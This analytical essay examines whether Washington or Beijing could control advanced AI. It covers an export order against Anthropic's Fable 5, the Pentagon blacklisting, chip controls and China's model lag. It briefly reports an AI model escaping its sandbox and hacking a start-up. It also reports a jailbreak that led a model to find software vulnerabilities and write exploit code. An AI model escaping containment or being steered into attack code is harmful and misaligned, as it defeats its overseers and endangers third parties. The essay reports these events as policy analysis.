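The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein reports this account, in which the order was a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety.

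Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested other models and found that all of them could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 denied them very little. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak.

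Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation handles this kind of assessment (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers from the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. At least one of these accounts seems incomplete. Some critics had less sympathy for Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a firm that keeps describing its product as a weapon will eventually persuade a government that it is one.

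The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

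Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. The company promised designated agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and staff to help test them. It also promised prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and a significant share of computing power for government research. A new filter now blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Although the company had disputed the finding and the process, it ended up under closer supervision than before.

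OpenAI's case may be more telling because the government issued no order. At the government's request, the company limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company thought optimal. The request probably carried some of the force of an order, given what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before.

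The government stopped the sale of a product, though. The June order left the weights where they were and did not prevent Anthropic's American staff from using the models in their own research. A decisive system might never go on sale. In the scenarios that most worry realists, a lab uses its best model to build the next one, and a ban on foreign users would interfere with that only by excluding the lab's foreign researchers. The order is therefore good evidence that Washington can shut down a public service, but much weaker evidence that it could shut down a lab's internal research.

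### The Pentagon's blacklist

The February dispute was about getting Anthropic to lift its restrictions on the use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. These facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

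On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label associated with suppliers that might spy or sabotage, or he might use emergency production powers to compel it to provide the service without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

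Two courts then reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires, and exceeded its authority under the statute. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to models it had already delivered, a claim the government later abandoned.

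The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that they were irrelevant. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Lin's finding about secret access does not remove this concern, because a company that cannot alter a delivered model still decides how the next one behaves.

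As a result, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other agencies can still buy it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to it. If the ruling stands, the government could use the same statute against any other domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out.

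The designation punished Anthropic for its refusal but did not reverse it. It also deprived the Pentagon of a product that Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities". The government had trouble carrying out its threat to do without Anthropic's model because it needed the best one. Officials kept negotiating a contract immediately after the blacklisting, and by August the government was discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work.

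### Levers short of a takeover

Procurement is the government's mildest remaining way to put pressure on AI labs. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its objections. Competition between labs thus gives the government most of what it wants from willing labs. But control of advanced AI depends on the lab that develops it first, which might be an unwilling one.

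Suppose one American lab has a 40% chance of winning the race to advanced AI and another has a 20% chance. If the government has a 50% chance of being able to command the first lab and a 90% chance for the second, its overall chance of controlling advanced AI through these labs is 38%. If those two levels of command were swapped, so that the leading lab was the more compliant one, the chance would be 46%. The government would therefore do better to secure the leading lab's cooperation than to get promises from the others.

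The Defense Production Act, the Korean War-era emergency power that Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other orders. That could be very useful in a race, for instance to give one project first call on chips or data centres. It is less clear that the Act could force a company to make a product it does not offer, such as a model retrained to comply with requests it now refuses. The administration has not tested this, and by the end of that February week it had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the blacklist, as Lawfare noted. Even if an order were valid, the engineers needed to carry it out could work slowly or resign.

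Public ownership would last longer than an emergency order, and the federal government has recent precedents in other industries. In 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised, but got no seat on the board. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel the same year, the president obtained a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A tenth of Anthropic would cost about $97 billion at its May valuation, so the government would probably have to trade something for a stake.

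A passive stake in an AI lab would give Washington a share of the profits but very little control. A golden share could give it more control if it included a veto over decisions such as selling the company or moving model weights abroad. But a veto, like an export control, only blocks actions. To direct research, the government would need board seats or a contract, and officials who can tell whether the lab is following instructions.

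The administration's main framework for new models is officially voluntary. A June executive order invites developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. No statute requires developers to accept, but those that decline have to consider what happened with Fable 5. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next lab come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

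Congress may turn some of this into law. In July an OpenAI model under test escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked a technology start-up. A Republican and a Democrat in the House responded with an AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports. A shutdown law could cover systems that are not yet on sale, which the June order did not. It would not settle who directs a system that everybody wants to keep running.

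### What holds Washington back

The courts have limited the government's power unevenly, partly because the government can act faster than they can. Judge Lin stopped one designation within weeks. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other, saying that a single company's financial losses weighed less than judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic had presented evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The export controls lasted 18 days. A president who acts first can do a lot before a final ruling, especially if AI is improving quickly.

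Seizing a whole company would be harder to defend in court. In 1952 President Truman took over the steel mills to keep production going during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had given him no such power, though the justices did not doubt that steel mattered. A president who wanted to take over an AI lab would therefore be on much safer legal ground with a statute, but getting one would take longer.

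Congress has so far asked questions more than it has legislated. Six days after the June order, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, what the standard was for lifting it, and whether the department had evaluated other models in the same way. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler told the House in July that a notice of this kind needed no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that major policy was increasingly being made through private letters to single companies. The committee was also considering the department's request to raise its export enforcement budget from $122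 million to $301 million, which gives legislators a way to press for answers.

A company's wealth also limits the government's control over it, but gives its owners more to lose. The Pentagon's $200 million agreement was worth about 0.02% of Anthropic's valuation, which helps explain why the company could afford to lose it. But that valuation depends on selling models to the public, and the June order stopped those sales overnight. Bove argues that open hostility with the administration could endanger the share sale.

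The government can also exert control over AI labs by restricting their foreign researchers, but this may do as much harm as good. The June order covered Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could lock out some of the people needed to repair the model and, over time, make it hard for American labs to recruit abroad. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American labs would go home. If he is right, tighter government control would strengthen China, the rival it was aimed at, as State A's takeover strengthened its rival in the earlier example.

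The chips come from abroad, so even if the US government seized every AI data centre in the country, it would still depend on Taiwan for the next generation of machines. If the takeover frightened suppliers or allies, it could slow the project the government had just acquired.

### The state, the president or the company

"American control" could mean different things. The state might control advanced AI through laws that bind officials as well as companies. A president might control it personally, through appointees and threats. A company might control it and decide what to offer the government. Outsiders could tell these apart by looking at how decisions get made.

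| Who is in control | How decisions get made | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| The state under law | Officials apply a statute, and courts or Congress can overrule them | Published standards for every developer, written reasons, a right of appeal, inspectors who understand the systems |
| A president | The president and close appointees decide case by case | Private letters, terms that vary by company, penalties that follow public criticism, relief after a personal settlement |
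| A company | Executives and directors decide, and the state is a customer | Usage terms that bind ministries, officials who learn of new abilities from the developer, threats that fail to change its conduct |

The June 2026 order was only partly consistent with the rule of law. It cited a statute, and the government lifted it after a technical fix. But the administration sent it in a private letter to one company, without published standards, and reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. Under the rule of law, an informed observer should be able to tell why the government acted. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration and has criticised its treatment of Anthropic, told his followers that he couldn't tell whether the motive was a campaign against the company or extreme caution about national security.

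Judge Lin reached a firmer conclusion about the February measures, finding that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. Her ruling and the D.C. Circuit's also show that the law still applies to the government, which had to defend itself in both courts and lost in one.

The evidence for company control is weaker than Trump suggested when he complained that Anthropic was trying to dictate how the military fights. Anthropic's usage policy was a contractual promise that it could not enforce technically. The company could not see how the Pentagon used the model, and it repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. With today's models, a company loses most of its control over a government customer once it delivers the model, but it still makes its own choices about the next one. Those choices would matter far more if the next model were decisive, or if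 the company kept it only for its own use.

A ranking of states would count a president's personal control of advanced AI as American control, but citizens, allies and the labs have good reason to care about the difference. Lab executives who expect fair rules have some reason to show the government their best systems early, but they have reason to say less if they expect to lose their company the next time they quarrel with an official. The government would then lack the information it needs to control those systems.

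### Racing, slowing and the American lead

American officials and lab leaders disagree about how fast to develop AI, and they do not split along the usual line between regulators and industry. The administration has presented itself as removing obstacles. In May 2025 it announced the end of a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights under export control, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation. The 2026 executive order praised cuts to bureaucratic constraints on developers. Yet in the same month the administration took a leading model off the market, and CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI to nuclear weapons.

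Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for stronger government powers only days before the June letter. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. In June the two sides seemed to swap positions, with Sacks defending a recall on safety grounds and Anthropic objecting to it. Amodei's position is consistent if he cares most about the process, though a critic could answer that companies rarely approve of a process when the decision goes against them.

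Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He preferred to write few rules in advance and keep the power to intervene. This lets labs race until an official becomes alarmed. Amodei's approach would slow some releases in a predictable way. Neither approach necessarily slows development. A 30-day review before release makes customers wait, including foreign ones, but the lab can keep training its next model. The review might also protect the lead, since rivals would get the model later and have less time to distil it.

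A halt to research, by contrast, could sharply reduce the leader's advantage if progress is accelerating. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, the leader ended up nearly nine times as capable as its rival. If the leader alone had paused for one month, it would have been slightly less than four times as capable at the same date. With steady doublings every 12 months, the same pause would have cut its advantage only from about 1.41 times to 1.33. An official who believes that AI will soon accelerate its own development therefore has a strong reason to fear a pause that binds only American labs. That official also has the strongest reason to worry about losing control of the resulting AI, and might accept a pause if China could be held to it too.

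## China

China ranks second because it has most of what advanced AI requires but far too few good chips. Its labs release models that are months behind the best American ones, its electricity supply is growing quickly, and its ruling party can give companies orders that an American president would have to defend in court. But the United States has about seven times as much recorded computing power. China could come first if the chip shortage mattered less than it seems to, if it ended in time, or if the United States slowed down.

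### How far behind the models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models run from almost nothing to more than a year, largely because they measure different things. The longest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts how long ago an American model first beat it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14, and every model that led the index was American. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the gap at 6.5 months.

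The US government estimates a slightly longer gap. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, from August 2025, although it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. CAISI's result deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI used private tests, and a developer cannot tune a model to tests it has never seen. CAISI also reported that the gap was widening, whereas an index from the testing firm Artificial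 Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure the gap from different dates. CAISI's eight months runs from the release of the model that V4 Pro resembles, while Epoch AI counts from the point at which the leader moved beyond that level. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows the difference. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, and no American model did clearly better until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. K2.6 therefore arrived eight months after the United States reached roughly its level, but only five months after the United States moved beyond it.

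Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Open models were behind by four months on average, but the method counts a model as having caught up unless the older model is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring an outright higher score lengthens the gap to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed labs do not always release their best systems, so the true gap is probably longer than four months.

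Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7%, which looks the smallest, measures a gap in leaderboard scores rather than time. People compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Top models on such leaderboards score around 1,500, so 2.7% is a lead of about 40 points, which under the usual scoring formula means winning about 56% of the votes. Both models can answer many everyday questions well, so the votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest problems, which matter most for advanced AI.

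Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument that China was catching up. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the company calls it the world's largest open-weight system, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that K3 topped a widely watched coding leaderboard within hours, a first for a Chinese model. It also cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The commentator thezvi was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, putting the model at least four months behind and probably six, and noting that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

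K3 did much worse at hacking. The American and British institutes tested it together in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), partly by asking models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models, tested without their usual safeguards, scored 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the attack once in ten attempts.

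| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American scores on a combined index | 2023–2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the same index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on CAISI's own set of tests | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Open-weight and closed models | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
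| thezvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier, by overall judgement | July 2026 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Stanford HAI | Users' votes between answers | 2026 | 2.7% of the score |

About six months is a reasonable central estimate of China's lag in released models, though American labs have released stronger ones since K3. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He may have been boasting or thinking of unreleased models. The same lag also matters more as progress speeds up, which is why thezvi calls the months "denser now".

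Even a six-month lag is surprisingly short for a country with a seventh of the leader's chips. At the rate the world's computing power is growing, about 3.3-fold a year, such a country would need about 20 months to reach the leader's present total. If better training methods also tripled each chip's effective computing power every year, and Chinese labs learned them immediately, the expected lag would fall to about ten months. Something else must explain the remaining difference. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives much of the credit for K3 to Moonshot's small and very talented team. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes him alongside Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who argues that a small lab can train a near-frontier model on limited computing power even if it can't run the model for many customers.

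### Where the computing power comes from

Computing power missing from China's recorded holdings is part of the explanation. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents consists of chips made by Chinese firms, legal imports, smuggled chips, and capacity rented from data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025. The table combines these sources, so its rows do not add up exactly.

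| Route | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | about 1.2 million | implied by Epoch AI, which compares known smuggling cases with this total |
| Renting abroad | about 1.1 million | two-fifths of ChinaTalk's total |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI, through 2025 |

Epoch AI estimated the smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, such as the case in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. These cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gives a median of about 530,000. The second uses the work of reporters in China, who counted dealers and asked how much they sold, and it gives about 700,000. The two estimates are reasonably close, but each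 depends on a large guess. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the smuggling comes to light, but the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths.

Legal chip imports have depended on decisions in both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits, and China bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before Washington restricted sales in April 2025. Washington allowed sales again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports. Sales could grow again. In a November 2026 interview, Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

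Chinese chips have contained a lot of foreign technology. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 used processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to an Epoch AI study of the company's prospects. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company. Chinese firms had also stockpiled around 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

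### Huawei's memory bottleneck

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so their total computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

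Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, and China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled stacks. If Huawei used only Chinese-made stacks, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

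More memory alone will not bring Huawei close to Nvidia, because Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so the gap in total computing output is roughly 200 to 1. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 to 1 by 2028, but Nvidia's newer chips will by then get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei's. The output gap will therefore only halve, to about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese makers could supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year.

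Chinese chips lag because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together. It plans systems of 8,192 chips this year, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But Huawei's links slow down over longer distances, and its software is years behind Nvidia's.

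Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia leaves out other Chinese designers of AI chips, such as Cambricon, and Google, which designs its own in the United States. Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic when running a finished model. By that measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using Chinese memory to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. These differences are far too small to close a gap of 25 to 1.

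### The November 2026 rule on renting

Chinese firms could rent American chips that they could not legally buy, because the Commerce Department left cloud computing outside its export rules. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reversed this policy in a rule filed on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

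The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with headquarters or a parent in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already in place, and data centres that were serving such customers before it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the other main terms. Suppliers must keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, data centres that share workloads count as one, and systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company that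 meets reporting requirements.

If the rule ended all renting, China would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's stock instead of 16%. The loss will probably be smaller, because BIS will decide on licences case by case and some customers will use intermediaries to hide their identity. But larger jobs are harder to hide. A company that wanted 20,000 chips without a licence would have to spread them over at least 27 data centres. That might work for answering customers' questions, but not for a single training run, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly. Linking the sites to allow this would bring them back under the rule.

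The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had pressed for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The administration was also divided. BIS's announcement (2026) unusually describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. A court challenge could weaken the rule, and so could a change of mind in the White House, which Chinese officials have good reason to seek.

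### How the Party commands companies

The Chinese Communist Party has much more power over Chinese labs than Washington has over American ones. Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Larger private firms usually have a Party committee, and the state also holds a small stake with special rights in some of them. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

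In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. Ma largely disappeared from view for months, and Ant restructured its business as the regulators wanted. When Anthropic angered the US government, it sued, won in one court and kept selling to other customers, which no Chinese AI company could expect to do.

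| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model's release | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Compulsory registration and security assessment for public services |
| When a company refuses | Blacklisting or emergency controls, which courts can overturn | Fines, blocked deals, detention or loss of management, with little chance of appeal |
| Inside the company | Contracts and requests | Party committees and, in some firms, board seats |
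| Over the machines | Most are on American soil or belong to American firms | Many of those in use are in other countries |

The last row is a weakness for Beijing. The Party can tell a Chinese company what to do with a rented server, but the November rule may let Washington take the server away. Publishing models also limits the Party's control. Once Moonshot releases K3's files, neither the company nor the Party can recall them, so nobody would have exclusive control of a decisive system released in the same way. Beijing could forbid such a release, but only if somebody recognised the danger in time. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says he is surprised that Beijing allows open releases of models as strong as K3. He attributes this mostly to the Party's failure to take extreme risks seriously, and partly to the labs' lack of chips for serving customers themselves.

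Government direction can also slow a lab down. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, reportedly at officials' urging. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek would probably have produced a better model sooner if the government had left it alone.

Tighter Party control over China's labs would add little to the country's chance of controlling advanced AI. Suppose the labs have a 20% chance of building it first and keeping it, and the Party has a 90% chance of commanding them if they do. Perfect command would raise China's chance of control from 18% to 20%, while doubling the labs' chance would raise it to 36%. China's main problem is therefore building advanced AI first, whereas the US government also has to worry about whether its labs will obey.

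### Whether Beijing is racing

People who study China disagree about whether its government is trying to build advanced AI before the United States or mainly wants to use AI widely. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, has argued, including in testimony, that Beijing's priority is to put AI to work across the economy. Official plans support this view. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it set no comparable target for superintelligence.

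Beijing's refusal of the H20 also suggests that it doesn't expect the next two years to decide everything, because a government that did would presumably take every chip it could get. Its tolerance of open releases suggests the same, since they let American competitors study and use China's best work. The Decoder reports that the American coding company Cursor built one of its models on a Chinese one.

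The case that China is racing rests more on companies and chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of building superintelligence. The state has put tens of billions of dollars into making chips at home. Chinese buyers have smuggled in American chips on a huge scale, and selling the smuggled chips inside China is legal. China may also have refused Nvidia's H20 to prepare for a long race, since Chinese chip designers would have fewer customers if Nvidia supplied everyone.

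It is hard to tell a country that does not want to race from one that lacks the chips to do so, because both would train fewer large models, look for cheaper methods and emphasise practical uses. What Beijing did with plentiful chips would be better evidence. Chan's view would look much weaker if it steered them toward a few giant training projects, and stronger if it spread them among factories, hospitals and local governments. For now, the evidence suggests that some Chinese labs are racing and that their government supports them without relying entirely on their success.

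China is not racing for the frontier in four of the eight possible worlds in Sullivan and Feldman's *Foreign Affairs* framework. The distinction matters because the same American policy can have opposite effects. Chip controls gain the United States time if China is racing, but if it isn't, they do less good and may persuade Beijing that it has to start. American politicians and companies also have reasons to favour the view that China is racing. David Sacks, for example, cited the Chinese progress behind K3 as proof that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with heavy regulation.

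### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026 before December. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. That week Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). After the summit he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress and that he would not be "putting on brakes".

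They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. The Chinese account did not mention chips, although China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the rule that week.

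Neither meeting produced an announced limit on what either country may build. A channel for incidents could still be valuable if an AI system caused damage across a border and each government suspected the other, but it would not stop a race, since both sides could use it while building as fast as they liked. Xi's language also fits either view of Chinese intentions. He might ask for talks because he worries about losing control of AI, or because China is behind and he wants the other country to slow down.

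### Routes to first place

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, can keep China close because it is much cheaper than discovering good answers independently, but it probably can't put China ahead. thezvi thinks Moonshot distilled Claude to help train K3, but that this explains only part of K3's quality. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also thinks distillation alone could not have produced K3's results. Chinese labs evidently do a good deal of original work.

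Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. If an American lab kept its best model for internal research, Chinese labs could distill only older ones and would have to steal the best model's weights to copy it. Safeguards may also limit which skills can be copied. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain K3's poor results at hacking, perhaps because American models refuse the questions a copier would most need to ask.

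China's advantage in electricity is large but mostly unused by AI. It generates more than twice as much power as the United States and adds hundreds of gigawatts of capacity a year. Stanford HAI's figures for the end of 2025 imply about 1.7 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so Huawei's entire 2026 output would need around 1.5 gigawatts. Even if Huawei's chips used three times as much power for the same work, they would need less than 5 gigawatts. China could easily supply that, so more power stations would not give it more AI until it had more chips. If Nvidia sold China large numbers of chips, AI would quickly use more of this electricity, because Chinese developers could probably connect the chips faster than American ones could.

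Manufacturing could matter more once capable AI exists. A state that can turn designs into large numbers of drones, robots and ships may gain more military power from a slightly worse model than its rival does from a better one. This helps China most if AI progress levels off or if China and its rival stay close, and much less if a lead of a few months is enough to disarm a rival.

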